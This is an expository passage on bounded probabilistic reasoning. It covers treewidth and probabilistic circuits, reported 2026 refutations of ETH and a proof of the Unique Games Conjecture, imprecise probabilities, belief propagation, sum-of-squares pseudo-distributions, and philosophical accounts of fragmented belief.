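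The reasoner's beliefs are coherent, since they come from a joint distribution. Someone who understands the wiring could still win money from the reasoner on every toss by looking at the coins and betting on the lamp. This isn't a Dutch book, because the reasoner counts a lit lamp with two heads as a possible world, and the bettor would lose in that world.

If Z were merely shorthand for "exactly one coin lands heads", no world could contain both two heads and Z, but the tree would still give that combination a probability of 1/8. The reasoner would regard 12.5 cents as a fair price for a ticket that can never pay out, so its beliefs would be incoherent. A restricted model is coherent only with respect to the logical links built into it.

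Allowing a slightly higher treewidth solves the problem for two coins, but not in general. Suppose the lamp is connected to 20 coins and lights when an odd number of them land heads. Any 20 of the 21 statements are independent, so a network over these statements misses the pattern completely unless one bag holds all 21, which requires a table with about two million rows.

The reasoner can represent this pattern with much smaller bags if it adds statements of the form "an odd number of the first k coins landed heads". Each depends only on the one before it and on the newest coin, so three statements per bag are enough, and the treewidth is 2. The pattern needed large bags only because the original list had no statement for the running tally.

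### Probabilistic circuits

A *probabilistic circuit* can include such tallies without anyone naming them. It builds a distribution out of sums and products. Write [X] for a quantity that is 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false, and [not X] for the reverse. This circuit describes the lamp with two coins:

½ · [X] · (½ · [Y] · [not Z] + ½ · [not Y] · [Z])
+ ½ · [not X] · (½ · [Y] · [Z] + ½ · [not Y] · [not Z])

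The circuit gives 1/4 for each of the four worlds that occur and 0 for the others, so it represents the distribution exactly. To get the probability that the lamp is lit when nobody has seen the coins, we set [Z] to 1, [not Z] to 0, and all four coin quantities to 1. One pass through the circuit then adds up all the worlds in which the lamp is lit, giving ½ · ½ + ½ · ½ = ½.

This shortcut is valid only if the circuit is decomposable and smooth. *Decomposability* means that the parts of a product concern different statements. The product [X] · [not X] is not decomposable, and the shortcut fails on it because the product is 0 in every world, but setting both quantities to 1 gives 1. *Smoothness* means that the parts of a sum concern the same statements. The sum ½ · [X] + ½ · [Y] is not smooth. Its values in the four worlds add up to 2, but the shortcut gives 1, because the first part doesn't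 account for Y having two possible values and the second doesn't account for X having two.

A circuit with both properties gives the exact probability of any partial description of the world in time proportional to the circuit's size. A conditional probability takes two passes through the circuit and a division.

*Determinism*, a further property, requires that at most one part of each sum is nonzero in any given world. The lamp circuit has this property. In a deterministic circuit, the reasoner can find the most probable world by replacing every sum with a maximum. Without determinism, this method can return the wrong world. If two parts of a sum each give world A a probability of 0.2, and one part gives world B 0.3, the method returns B, although A has 0.4 in total.

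Some questions can remain hard to compute even with determinism. A doctor may want the most probable combination of diseases, whatever the values of all the other facts in the model. Finding it requires maximizing over some statements and summing over the rest, which can be hard even when treewidth is low. Kwisthout (2015) gives further conditions that make the problem tractable, including that the best answer has a high probability.

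These properties can require a larger circuit. The simplest useful circuits have a single sum whose parts are products over individual statements. In the example of the twenty coins and the lamp, flipping one coin changes whether the number of heads is even, so changing any single statement, whether about a coin or the lamp, makes the lamp wrong. A part that left any statement uncertain would therefore give some probability to a world that never occurs. Each part must describe exactly one world, and 2^20 worlds are possible, so the circuit needs over a million parts. A deeper circuit that keeps a running tally needs fewer than 120 sums and products.

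Depth doesn't always help this much. James Martens and Venkatesh Medabalimi proved in 2014 that some distributions need exponentially large circuits of any depth if the circuits must be smooth and decomposable. Their example chooses uniformly at random among the ways to connect n towns with n − 1 roads. A formula using determinants quickly gives the probability that any chosen set of roads is included, even though a smooth, decomposable circuit for the same distribution must be exponentially large.

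Determinism can be just as limiting. Simone Bova and colleagues proved in 2016 that requiring it can make the smallest decomposable circuit exponentially larger. Their proof is for the logical version of these circuits, which uses "and" and "or" in place of products and sums. A reasoner that wants to find the most probable worlds efficiently may have to give up distributions it could otherwise represent.

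Any network of low treewidth converts to a small circuit, and so do some networks of high treewidth. Suppose exactly ten of twenty trains will be late, and every set of ten is equally probable. No two trains are independent, even given the status of all the others, so a network with one statement per train has treewidth 19. But a circuit that keeps a running count of late trains needs only a few hundred parts.

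Circuits generally fit real data such as photographs and prose less closely than the best neural networks do. A neural network that predicts each word from the ones before it also defines a single joint distribution over texts, but its construction doesn't ensure that queries about that distribution can be answered quickly. For example, the probability of the tenth word, when the first nine are unspecified, is a sum over every possible nine-word opening.

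### Does fast inference require low treewidth?

Since October 2026, there has been less evidence for the belief, held by many researchers, that low treewidth is the only structural property of a network that makes exact inference fast.

Kwisthout and colleagues had argued for it from the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem in which each condition involves at most three basic statements. Under ETH, there is a constant c above zero such that every method for solving 3-SAT with n basic statements takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which still allows a method for 3-SAT that is slower than polynomial but faster than exponential.

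Kwisthout and colleagues showed how to turn a constraint problem, such as colouring a map, into a Bayesian network. Each unknown becomes a variable with equally probable values, and each constraint becomes a statement whose truth depends on two of the unknowns. A further statement is true only if all the constraints hold. Linking it directly to every constraint would create a huge bag, so they used a series of "and" statements laid out along a tree decomposition of the problem. The network's treewidth is then at most three higher than the problem's. Fast inference on networks of high treewidth would therefore solve constraint problems of high treewidth fast, and Dániel Marx had proved in 2007 that this would contradict ETH.

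ETH is false. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation in October 2026, with computer-checkable proofs produced by their AI systems. According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. OpenAI's method takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, apart from a polynomial factor, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on Computational Complexity. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute ETH. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in late November in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

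Both algorithms also count solutions, and exact inference involves counting. If each condition in the previous section's coin network depends on at most three coins, the new algorithms take less than exponential time to compute the exact probability that all the conditions hold.

This has no practical effect. With logarithms to base 2, the factor log log n / √log n is still 1 at n = 65,536, and constants make it far worse in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that it tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store such an input.

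The theorem that Kwisthout and colleagues proved still holds, but it shows only that a sufficiently fast inference method would refute ETH, so with ETH false it no longer supports their conclusion. Kwisthout's later extension of the claim to most-probable-explanation queries also loses its support. The conclusion could still be true. Fortnow points out that the falsity of ETH does not make the consequences people drew from it false, and that the new algorithm gives no improvement for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

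#### The argument that survives

Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008) had reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*. Their models have undirected links, each with a table of nonnegative weights instead of conditional probabilities. They asked whether there is a family of graphs with ever-growing treewidth on which inference stays easy for every choice of weights.

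A *minor* of a graph is what remains after deleting some points and lines and merging some neighbouring points. Inference on a minor is never harder than inference on the full graph, because the reasoner can reproduce the minor by choosing the full graph's tables. It deletes a line by giving it a table of equal weights, which has no effect, and merges two points by using a table that forces them to have the same truth value.

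No easy family of graphs can exist, because it would make inference on planar graphs easy, and that problem is NP-hard. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that every graph of sufficiently high treewidth has a large grid as a minor. Every planar graph, meaning one that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, is a minor of some grid. The reasoner could therefore rewrite any inference problem on a planar graph as a problem on a member of the easy family.

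This works only if the treewidth needed to guarantee a grid isn't exponentially larger than the grid. In 2008 the best proven bound was exponential, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues had to assume a polynomial one. *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem* (Chekuri and Chuzhoy, 2013) proved that assumption. The first version of its bound showed that a treewidth of about g^98 guarantees a g-by-g grid. *Towards Tight(er) Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem* (Chuzhoy and Tan, 2019) lowered this to about g^9.

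The main result now needs only one unproved assumption, NP ⊄ P/poly, which means that some problems in NP have no fast solution even with a different program for each input length, no matter how long the programs take to prepare. The proof needs this version because it relies on finding the grid inside each graph beforehand. The assumption is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, but the refutation of ETH doesn't affect it, since the new 3-SAT algorithms still take much longer than polynomial time.

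So the main result still holds. For every family of graphs, inference time must grow faster than any polynomial in the treewidth. If a network's treewidth grows like some fixed power of its size, as in grids, no method can guarantee polynomial-time inference from the graph alone.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used ETH only to show how much faster than a polynomial the running time must grow. For planar graphs of treewidth k, for example, they derived a lower bound of about 2^√k steps. That bound is no longer supported. The surviving result doesn't rule out a method that takes k^(log k) steps. For a treewidth of 64, such a method would take 2^36 steps, or about 69 billion, compared with 2^64 for the standard method.

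Other evidence about the exact rate has held up unevenly. Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh (2018), in *Known Algorithms on Graphs of Bounded Treewidth are Probably Optimal*, assumed a stronger version of ETH, which is also false, to show that standard methods for several graph problems could not be improved, even from 2^k to 1.99^k. Lampis (2026), in *k-Sum Hardness Implies tw-SETH*, shows that a method that solved 3-SAT in 1.99^k steps for treewidth k, apart from a polynomial factor, would also make it possible to find a given number of entries in a list that add up to a target faster than researchers think possible. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, use a separate conjecture to argue that inference needs *memory* exponential in a measure related to treewidth.

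A reasoner choosing a restricted design today should therefore keep treewidth low or exploit something besides the shape of the graph. The theorem of Chandrasekaran and colleagues covers methods that must work for every choice of numbers. It doesn't apply to tables that depend only on how many causes are present, or to circuits that keep a running count, because their numbers have a special pattern.

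### A fixed list of statements

All the models so far begin with a list of basic statements, and a reasoner that uses one has beliefs only about what it can build from the list. Three hundred statements about the weather and the railways can be combined with "and", "or" and "not" in an enormous number of ways, but those combinations still can't express some ordinary thoughts.

A reasoner with a finite list of statements can't express some general claims. It can express "Every train today will be late" if the list has a statement for each of today's trains, but not "Every train that ever runs on this line in the rain will be late", because no finite list covers all those trains. The reasoner can partly get around this limit with a template, a rule such as "if it rains, each train is late with probability 0.9", which generates a network for whatever trains are under discussion. But the resulting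 network can need a lot of computation. For example, if the template makes any two trains on the same track affect each other, fifty trains on one track produce a network in which every train is linked to every other, with treewidth 49.

New concepts cause a different difficulty. Suppose the reasoner hears about a possible railway strike for the first time. Updating on evidence only moves probability between the worlds it already has, and none of them specifies whether there is a strike. It has to split each world in two, one with a strike and one without. De Finetti's theorem ensures that it can do this without changing any of its old probabilities. But coherence allows the strike any probability from 0 to 1, and does not limit how strongly a strike would affect the trains. Nor can the reasoner use coherence to determine whether its old figure of 0.7 for a late train was too low because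 it had overlooked strikes. A person or a language model could suggest numbers, but coherence does not guarantee that they are any good.

A restricted reasoner also has trouble with claims about itself. It could add "my estimates for late trains are usually too high" to its list, but only as one more basic statement, with no built-in connection to the estimates it describes. A stronger connection can lead to paradox. Let S be the statement "I give S a probability below 0.5". If the reasoner gives S a probability of 0.3, then S is true, and a reasoner that can inspect its own beliefs should be sure of it. If it gives S a probability of 0.8, then S is false, and it should be sure of that. Leaving statements about its own beliefs off the list avoids the paradox, but then the reasoner can't form beliefs about its own reliability.

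### Intervals instead of exact probabilities

A reasoner could also claim less about each statement. The statistician Peter Walley developed the main theory of this in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). The reasoner has two prices for a ticket on a statement instead of one fair price. The *lower probability* is the most it would pay for a ticket, and the *upper probability* is the least it would accept to sell one. It doesn't have to trade at prices between the two.

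Walley's theory has two standards of consistency. A reasoner *avoids sure loss* if no set of bets at its prices loses money in every world. This holds exactly when at least one joint distribution fits inside all the intervals. A reasoner is *coherent* in Walley's sense if, in addition, no interval is wider than it needs to be, so that for each endpoint there is a fitting distribution that reaches it.

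Suppose the reasoner's probability intervals are 0.6 to 0.7 for rain, 0.7 to 0.8 for a late train, and 0.2 to 0.5 for both. The reasoner avoids sure loss because probabilities such as 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4 fit all three intervals. But by the rule from the first section, the probability of both must be at least 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3, so no distribution that fits the intervals goes as low as 0.2. The reasoner says it would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket on both events, although its other prices already commit it to paying 30. Raising the lower probability of both to 0.3 makes the intervals coherent.

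Intervals let a reasoner distinguish a coin it knows to be fair (exactly 0.5) from a coin it knows nothing about (0 to 1). Giving every uncertain statement an interval from 0 to 1 is always safe, but then the reasoner has no opinions. Any narrower interval may again require logical knowledge that it lacks. In the earlier example of the two secret prime numbers, a reasoner might put the probability that the smaller one ends in 3 between 0.2 and 0.3. If it does end in 3, the reasoner would sell a ticket for 30 cents even though the ticket is certain to pay 1 euro.

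Intervals can also widen when the reasoner learns something. In the example of the lamp with two coins, suppose the tosses are independent and the first coin is known to be fair, but the second lands heads with unknown probability q. The lamp lights when exactly one coin lands heads, which has probability ½ · (1 − q) + ½ · q = ½ whatever q is. So the reasoner assigns exactly 0.5 both to the first coin landing heads and to the lamp lighting. If it then sees that the lamp is lit, the probability that the first coin landed heads becomes 1 − q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If it sees that the lamp is dark, the probability becomes q, which has the same range. Either observation therefore widens the reasoner's belief about the first coin from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, an effect statisticians call *dilation*.

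Intervals don't avoid the heavy computation either. Checking that a list of intervals avoids sure loss uses Nilsson's linear program with some of the equations replaced by inequalities, and the program still has one unknown for each world. An exact probability is an interval whose ends coincide, so the interval problem includes the original one and is at least as hard. Checking Walley's stronger standard means solving such a program for each end of each interval.

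Low treewidth also gives less protection when each entry in a Bayesian network's tables is an interval. In the rain example, suppose the probability of rain is 0.5 to 0.7, and the probability of a late train is 0.85 to 0.95 if it rains and 0.35 to 0.45 otherwise. The lowest possible probability of a late train is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.60, and the highest is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80. In a larger network, it may be hard to tell which end of each interval to use, because a choice that raises one probability can lower another further along. Six hundred entries give 2^600 combinations of ends. Cassio de Campos and Fabio Cozman proved in 2005 that inference in these networks can be NP-hard even when treewidth is bounded, a condition that makes inference easy in ordinary Bayesian networks.

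Intervals take little computation if the reasoner accepts ones that are wider than necessary. It can enforce the laws of probability within small groups of statements and ignore whatever follows only from larger groups. Dropping constraints can only widen the interval, so if the original beliefs are coherent, the interval it computes will contain the correct one.

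## Can beliefs be coherent piece by piece without being coherent as a whole?

A reasoner with exact probabilities can also save computation by checking only small groups of beliefs for coherence, but its beliefs as a whole may then fit no joint distribution.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara are about to vote yes or no on a proposal. The reasoner thinks each is equally likely to vote either way. It also knows that they are rivals, so for each pair it assigns probability 0.9 to the two voting differently.

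Any two of these three claims can each have probability 0.9. For instance, Anna and Clara might always vote the same way, while Ben votes against them 90% of the time. But with three voters and two options, at least two voters must agree, so at most two of the three claims can be true. Their probabilities can therefore add up to at most 2, but the reasoner's add up to 2.7. If it buys a ticket on each claim for 0.90, it pays 2.70 and gets back at most 2.

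Checking each pair's full distribution wouldn't reveal the problem. For Anna and Ben, the reasoner gives 0.05 to two yes votes, 0.05 to two no votes, and 0.45 to each of the two ways they could differ. These probabilities form a valid joint distribution, and the other pairs have the same one. Any two of these distributions also give the person they share the same probability of voting yes, 0.5.

### Locally consistent and globally realizable beliefs

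We can draw such beliefs as a graph, with a point for each yes-or-no variable and a line between each pair of variables whose joint probabilities the reasoner stores in a table. The tables are *locally consistent* if each one is a probability distribution and any two that share a variable give it the same probability. They are *globally realizable* if a single joint distribution over all the variables produces every table. Globally realizable tables are always locally consistent, but the tables in the voter example are locally consistent without being globally realizable.

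Local consistency is easy to check because it takes only four inequalities per line, or 179,400 for three hundred variables with every pair linked. For realizability, the number of inequalities generally grows faster than any polynomial in the number of variables, unless some widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. The triangle of voters needs only four more inequalities. The three probabilities that a pair of voters differ must add up to at most 2, and none may exceed the sum of the other two.

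Locally consistent beliefs are also coherent as a whole if the links between variables form a tree. Suppose the reasoner drops its table for Anna and Clara, which leaves a chain from Anna to Ben to Clara. It can then build a joint distribution by drawing Anna's vote with a fair coin, then Ben's from the Anna–Ben table given Anna's vote, then Clara's from the Ben–Clara table given Ben's vote. The result matches both tables because they give the same probability that Ben votes yes.

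The same procedure works on any tree, since each new variable has a line to only one of the variables already drawn. In the triangle, Clara has lines to both Anna and Ben, and her vote can't follow both tables. In the chain, Anna and Clara differ with probability 0.18, and this probability can't exceed 0.2 in any joint distribution that fits the two remaining tables. A reasoner can handle loops by storing one table over all the variables in each bag of a tree decomposition, but those tables are small only if the treewidth is low.

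### Belief propagation

*Belief propagation*, an algorithm Judea Pearl introduced in 1982, computes the probability of every variable by passing messages along the lines of the graph. Suppose the three voters are now friends. The reasoner's model gives each world a factor of 9 for every pair that votes the same way and a factor of 1 for every pair that differs. A world's weight is the product of its factors, and its probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all worlds.

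A message from Ben to Anna is two numbers that measure how strongly the information on Ben's side of the line favours a yes and a no from Anna. To compute the "yes" number, the algorithm considers both of Ben's possible votes. For each one, it multiplies the factor for that vote paired with a yes from Anna by any direct evidence about Ben and by the latest messages to Ben from everyone except Anna. It then adds the two results. To get Anna's probabilities of voting yes and no, the algorithm multiplies all the messages that reach her by any direct evidence about her, then scales the two products to add up to 1.

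On a tree, the algorithm starts at the ends, sends one message in each direction along every line, and gets exact answers. A triangle has no ends, so *loopy* belief propagation starts with neutral messages and keeps recomputing them until they stop changing, which may never happen. If the messages reach this *fixed point*, the tables they imply are locally consistent but may be neither realizable nor accurate.

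For example, suppose the reasoner gets evidence that favours a yes from Anna by 2 to 1. The correct probability that she says yes is 2/3, because her friendships don't favour yes over no. Loopy belief propagation settles on 0.87. It passes the evidence from Anna to Ben to Clara and back to Anna, and also around the loop the other way. When the evidence returns, the algorithm counts it again as if it were new.

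We can make the three voters rivals again, with a factor of 9 for each pair that votes differently and 1 for each pair that votes the same way. This model is coherent. Six of the eight worlds have two differing pairs and a weight of 81, and the two unanimous worlds have a weight of 1. Each pair differs in four of the six, so its probability of differing is 324/488, or about 0.66. But the neutral messages are already a fixed point, so the algorithm gives every pair a 0.9 probability of differing, which reproduces the incoherent beliefs we began with.

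A different starting point wouldn't help here, because a model with a single loop and no zero factors has only one fixed point. The voters aren't a special case, because for any locally consistent tables without zeros, we can construct a model that has them as a fixed point.

Jonathan Yedidia, William Freeman and Yair Weiss explained what the fixed points of loopy belief propagation mean. On a tree, the entropy of the whole distribution is the sum of the entropies of the single variables minus the mutual information between each pair of variables joined by a line. Loopy belief propagation in effect looks for the best locally consistent beliefs while assuming that this formula also holds on graphs with loops. That assumption can be badly wrong. Four fair coins that always match have a joint entropy of 1 bit, but if lines join all six pairs, the formula gives 4 − 6 = −2 bits, and a real entropy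 can't be negative.

The method works well when loops are long or links are weak, because a message then fades before it returns. In the voting model, the two numbers in a message are scaled to add up to 1, and each link shrinks the difference between them to 80% of its size. About half the difference survives a loop of three links, but only about 1% survives a loop of twenty. Wi-Fi and 5G equipment uses belief propagation to correct transmission errors, and engineers design the codes it uses to have few short loops.

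Kevin Murphy, Weiss and Michael Jordan tested the algorithm on four networks in 1999. When it converged, as it often did, its answers were usually close to the correct ones. But on the QMR-DT medical database, the beliefs oscillated and had no obvious relation to the correct answers.

### Pseudo-distributions

A reasoner can catch more contradictions by adding tests to local consistency. Let each vote be +1 for yes and −1 for no, and call the three votes a, b and c. The square (a + b + c)² isn't negative in any world, so its average can't be negative. Since a², b² and c² are always 1, the square equals 3 + 2(ab + bc + ac). The product ab is −1 when Anna and Ben differ and +1 when they agree, so if they differ with probability 0.9, its average is −0.8. The same is true of the other two pairs. The average of the square would then be 3 − 4.8 = −1.8, which is impossible, so the reasoner has found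 the contradiction without listing any worlds.

The *sum-of-squares* method applies all tests of this kind up to some level of complexity. A *pseudo-distribution of degree d*, where d is even, assigns an average to every product of at most d variables. The average of the constant 1 must be 1, and the average of the square of any polynomial of degree at most d/2 must be nonnegative. Every real joint distribution passes these tests. A pseudo-distribution can also be written as weights on worlds that add up to 1, where some weights may be negative as long as the resulting averages pass the same tests.

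Boaz Barak and David Steurer interpret pseudo-distributions as the beliefs of a reasoner with limited computing power. These beliefs satisfy every inequality that has a sum-of-squares proof of degree d, but they may violate one that needs a proof of higher degree.

For the voters, the degree 2 tests rule out a probability of 0.9 for each pair but allow 0.75, which makes the average of the square exactly zero. These beliefs are still incoherent, because they add up to 2.25 and at most two pairs can differ. The degree 4 tests rule them out. The quantity 1 minus half the number of differing pairs is 1 if the vote is unanimous and 0 otherwise, so it always equals its own square. It is a polynomial of degree 2, so its square is one of the tests at degree 4. The reasoner's beliefs give that square an average of 1 − 1.125 = −0.125, which fails the test because the average of a square can't be negative.

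The computation grows quickly with the degree d, because the method has to check a square table with a row for every product of at most d/2 variables. For three hundred variables, that is 301 rows at degree 2, 45,151 at degree 4, and about 4.5 million at degree 6. At degree 600, twice the number of variables, the tests include one for each world, which guarantees coherence, but the table is then larger than the list of worlds.

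The method misses some contradictions even at a high degree. Suppose the reasoner has many conditions, each stating whether the number of yes votes among three randomly chosen people is odd or even. With enough of these conditions, no world satisfies much more than half of them. Dima Grigoriev and Grant Schoenebeck independently proved that a pseudo-distribution can still give every condition probability 1, even when its degree is a fixed fraction of the number of people. Yet the conditions are simultaneous equations, so school algebra would quickly reveal the contradiction. Beliefs can therefore pass every sum-of-squares test of bounded degree even when another method would easily find a contradiction in them.

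### How good an efficient approximation can be

The *Max-Cut* problem gives one measure of how far a pseudo-distribution can be from coherence. In a group of people where some pairs are rivals, the problem is to find the largest number of rival pairs that can vote differently in one world. A reasoner with degree-2 beliefs may expect more differing pairs than any world allows, but Michel Goemans and David Williamson proved in 1995 that the excess is never more than about 14%. In the triangle it is 12.5%, because the reasoner can expect 2.25 differing pairs when the maximum is 2.

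A result from October 2026 shows that no efficient method can guarantee a better bound, unless P = NP. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, along with a computer-checkable version, of the *Unique Games Conjecture*, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game has many variables, each with the same finite set of possible values, and conditions that each link two variables so that the value of either determines the value of the other. A reasoner can easily tell whether all the conditions can hold at once by trying each value for one variable and following the links. The theorem concerns games in which they can't all hold.

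*The Unique Games Theorem*, as *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) summarises it, gives a polynomial-time translation from 3-SAT to unique games. If the 3-SAT problem has a solution, nearly all the conditions of the game can hold together. If not, hardly any can. These fractions can be made as close to one and zero as we like if the number of possible values is large enough. Telling the two kinds of game apart is therefore NP-hard.

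Some problems ask how many conditions of a given type can hold at once. Prasad Raghavendra had shown in 2008 that if the conjecture was true, no polynomial-time method could give a better worst-case guarantee for any of these problems than one standard technique, unless P = NP. The technique combines local consistency among the variables in each condition with the degree-2 test. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that, as a consequence, even a slight improvement on this technique is NP-hard. He also quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who notes that OpenAI proved the result for Max-Cut and other constraint problems without using the conjecture.

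So moving from degree 2 to degree 4 or 6 may help a reasoner on particular problems, as it does on the triangle, but it can't improve the worst-case guarantee for Max-Cut by any fixed amount. Before the proof, some researchers thought otherwise. Aaronson writes in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* that they suspected that if any algorithm could solve unique games in roughly polynomial time, it would be sum-of-squares.

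The theorem doesn't rule out methods that take more than polynomial but less than exponential time. Sanjeev Arora, Barak and Steurer had already found one for unique games in 2010.

### Fragmented beliefs

All these methods are meant to make beliefs agree where they overlap, but people's beliefs often don't. The philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis explained this by proposing that his beliefs were divided into *fragments*. Different situations called up different fragments, each of which was consistent, and no fragment contained all three beliefs.

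Robert Stalnaker used fragments to defend a simple theory of belief, on which a person's beliefs amount to the set of possible worlds the person has not ruled out. On its own, the theory implies logical omniscience. With fragments, a person can miss a conclusion because its premises are in different fragments. But mathematical truths hold in every world, so on Stalnaker's theory every fragment includes them. He replied that people who seem ignorant of a mathematical truth don't know what a sentence means. Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue that combining fragments with this reply fails, even if we accept his account of mathematical ignorance and all but the most extreme kinds of fragmentation.

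Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a fragmented mind with a table. Each row pairs a situation in which a person has to answer or choose with the information they can use immediately. For example, Jack can immediately say that his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H if someone mentions her name, but he can't remember who lives in 23-H if someone asks. A single list of Jack's beliefs can't describe this, because it would either include the fact that she lives there or leave it out.

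The table can also represent moments of insight. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers know how to spell "dreamt", but that knowledge isn't available for answering this question until they have solved the puzzle. Similarly, a phone book makes it easy to find a number from a name but very slow to find a name from a number.

In the version that Elga and Rayo prefer for decisions, each row contains a probability function, and the reasoner acts on whichever row fits the situation. Each row can be coherent even if the table isn't. Suppose one row assigns probability 0.7 to the train being late and another assigns it 0.4. A bookmaker who can control which row is in use can charge the reasoner 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if the train is late, switch rows, and buy the ticket back for 0.40, so the reasoner loses 0.30 whether or not the train is late.

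Logical thinking can reduce such conflicts. In Elga and Rayo's model, as *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) explains it, a person who works out a new logical connection adds it to every row. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2022) applies expected utility to choosing what to think about next. On that account, a rational person often makes their state of mind more unified but doesn't have to see every logical consequence.

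Staying fragmented may also have advantages. Elga and Rayo mention Andy Egan's suggestion that fragmentation may be practically indispensable for creatures whose senses are fallible but produce beliefs immediately. If such a creature's beliefs formed one connected system, a single misperception could affect all of them.

#### Which fragment is active?

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that the theory explains very little. Suppose someone believes that two streets are parallel, but only sometimes gives directions that fit this belief. According to the theory, the person acts on the belief when its fragment is active. But Norby argues that "active" can only mean that the fragment is guiding the person's behaviour, so the explanation is that people act on a belief when they act on it. If psychologists discover what makes people use a belief on a particular occasion, that discovery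 will explain the behaviour, and the fragments will add nothing to the explanation.

A weaker claim, that people act on each of their beliefs in some circumstances, doesn't help much, because people also sometimes act as if something were true when they don't believe it. For example, someone may talk as if a man has a gold tooth, just to keep a conversation moving, while knowing that the tooth isn't gold.

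Elga and Rayo reply that a table is useful if it has few enough rows to reveal a pattern. The row "Asked for a name, given an apartment number" covers many questions that Jack would fail to answer, so we can use it to predict his response to a new one. A table with a separate row for every question would only list his behaviour. They deliberately leave open what mechanism in the brain produces the pattern.

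Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, go further and treat fragments as separate stores of information in the mind. Some of their evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food, then hears the bell without food in a second room until it stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. On their account, the unlearning changed only the store active in the second room. Here the room helps determine which fragment is active, so the theory makes a prediction.

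This only partly answers Norby, because a single store with different retrieval cues might produce the same behaviour. Bendaña and Mandelbaum acknowledge that they don't know what evidence would distinguish poorly organised information from a poor search procedure. *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* similarly argues that when fragmentation seems to explain conflicting attitudes, the actual explanation is limited access to information. The objection has much less force against a computer program, since its designer can specify which store it uses in each situation.

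#### A web of questions

In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek thinks fragmentation allows too much inconsistency. If fragments don't constrain each other, a person can believe a claim in one fragment and its negation in another, and knowing what someone believes tells us little about what they don't believe.

Hoek instead treats beliefs as answers to questions, and these questions can overlap. "How old are Alice and Bob?" and "How old are Bob and Carmen?" both include the question of Bob's age. A minimally rational person's answers must agree about his age, but their answers as a whole needn't be consistent. Someone might believe that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob, and that Cob is taller than Hob. Each belief answers a question about two people's heights, and any two of the answers allow the same heights for the person they have in common. The contradiction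 appears only when someone considers all three heights together.

This is the voting triangle without the probabilities. Hoek's rule is a form of local consistency, and it is a reasonable standard for a bounded reasoner because a person can meet it by comparing related answers, without checking every belief against every other. But Hoek's claim that ordinary adults mostly meet it is empirical, and Jack's trouble with his neighbour's name shows why it may be too generous. Jack can answer only one of the questions "Who lives in 23-H?" and "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?", although both concern whether she lives in 23-H.

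### Reasoning with part of a model

A reasoner with one coherent model of the world could still give inconsistent answers if it uses only part of the model for each question. In *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem* (2015), Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman propose that people reason with small submodels, chosen by weighing accuracy against the amount of computation required. On their account, people may reasonably ignore alternative causes of an event.

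Suppose the full model includes a 10% chance of a railway strike, which would certainly make the train late. Without a strike, the probability of a late train is 0.7. Asked how likely the train is to be late, the reasoner ignores strikes and answers 0.70. Asked how likely it is that there is a strike and the train is late, and that there is no strike and the train is late, it has to include strikes and answers 0.10 and 0.63, which add up to 0.73. Ignoring strikes saved some computation but made the first answer slightly too low and inconsistent with the other two.

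*Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) models a reasoner that has the right network but doesn't follow all its implications. The reasoner considers the unobserved variables one at a time, and for each one it uses only some of the paths through the network, such as those with at most two links. It may also draw fewer conclusions from events it is imagining than from events it has observed.

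Beliefs that are coherent only piece by piece can explain the *winner's curse* in auctions. Suppose an object is worth the sum of two bidders' private estimates. One bidder's estimate is 40 euros, and the rival's is equally likely to be 20 or 60. The rival outbids the first bidder only with an estimate of 60, so the first bidder wins only when the rival's estimate is 20 and the object is worth 60 euros. A bidder who doesn't think through what winning would imply expects it to be worth 80, the average of 60 and 100. In an open auction, where the bidder can see the rival's bids, the same limited reasoning gives the correct answer. In experiments, people do bid more sensibly in open auctions than in equivalent sealed ones.

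The same model covers the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and the host then opens another with no prize behind it. Switching to the other closed door wins two times out of three, but the two closed doors seem equally good if the contestant considers which door the host opened and ignores how the first pick limited the host's choice.

Norby's objection applies here too. Ellis and Spiegler can choose which paths the reasoner follows, so a good fit with known experiments is weak evidence unless the same choice also predicts the results of new ones. They suggest testing the model with Kakuro, a number puzzle in which some hints should help people more than others that are logically just as informative.

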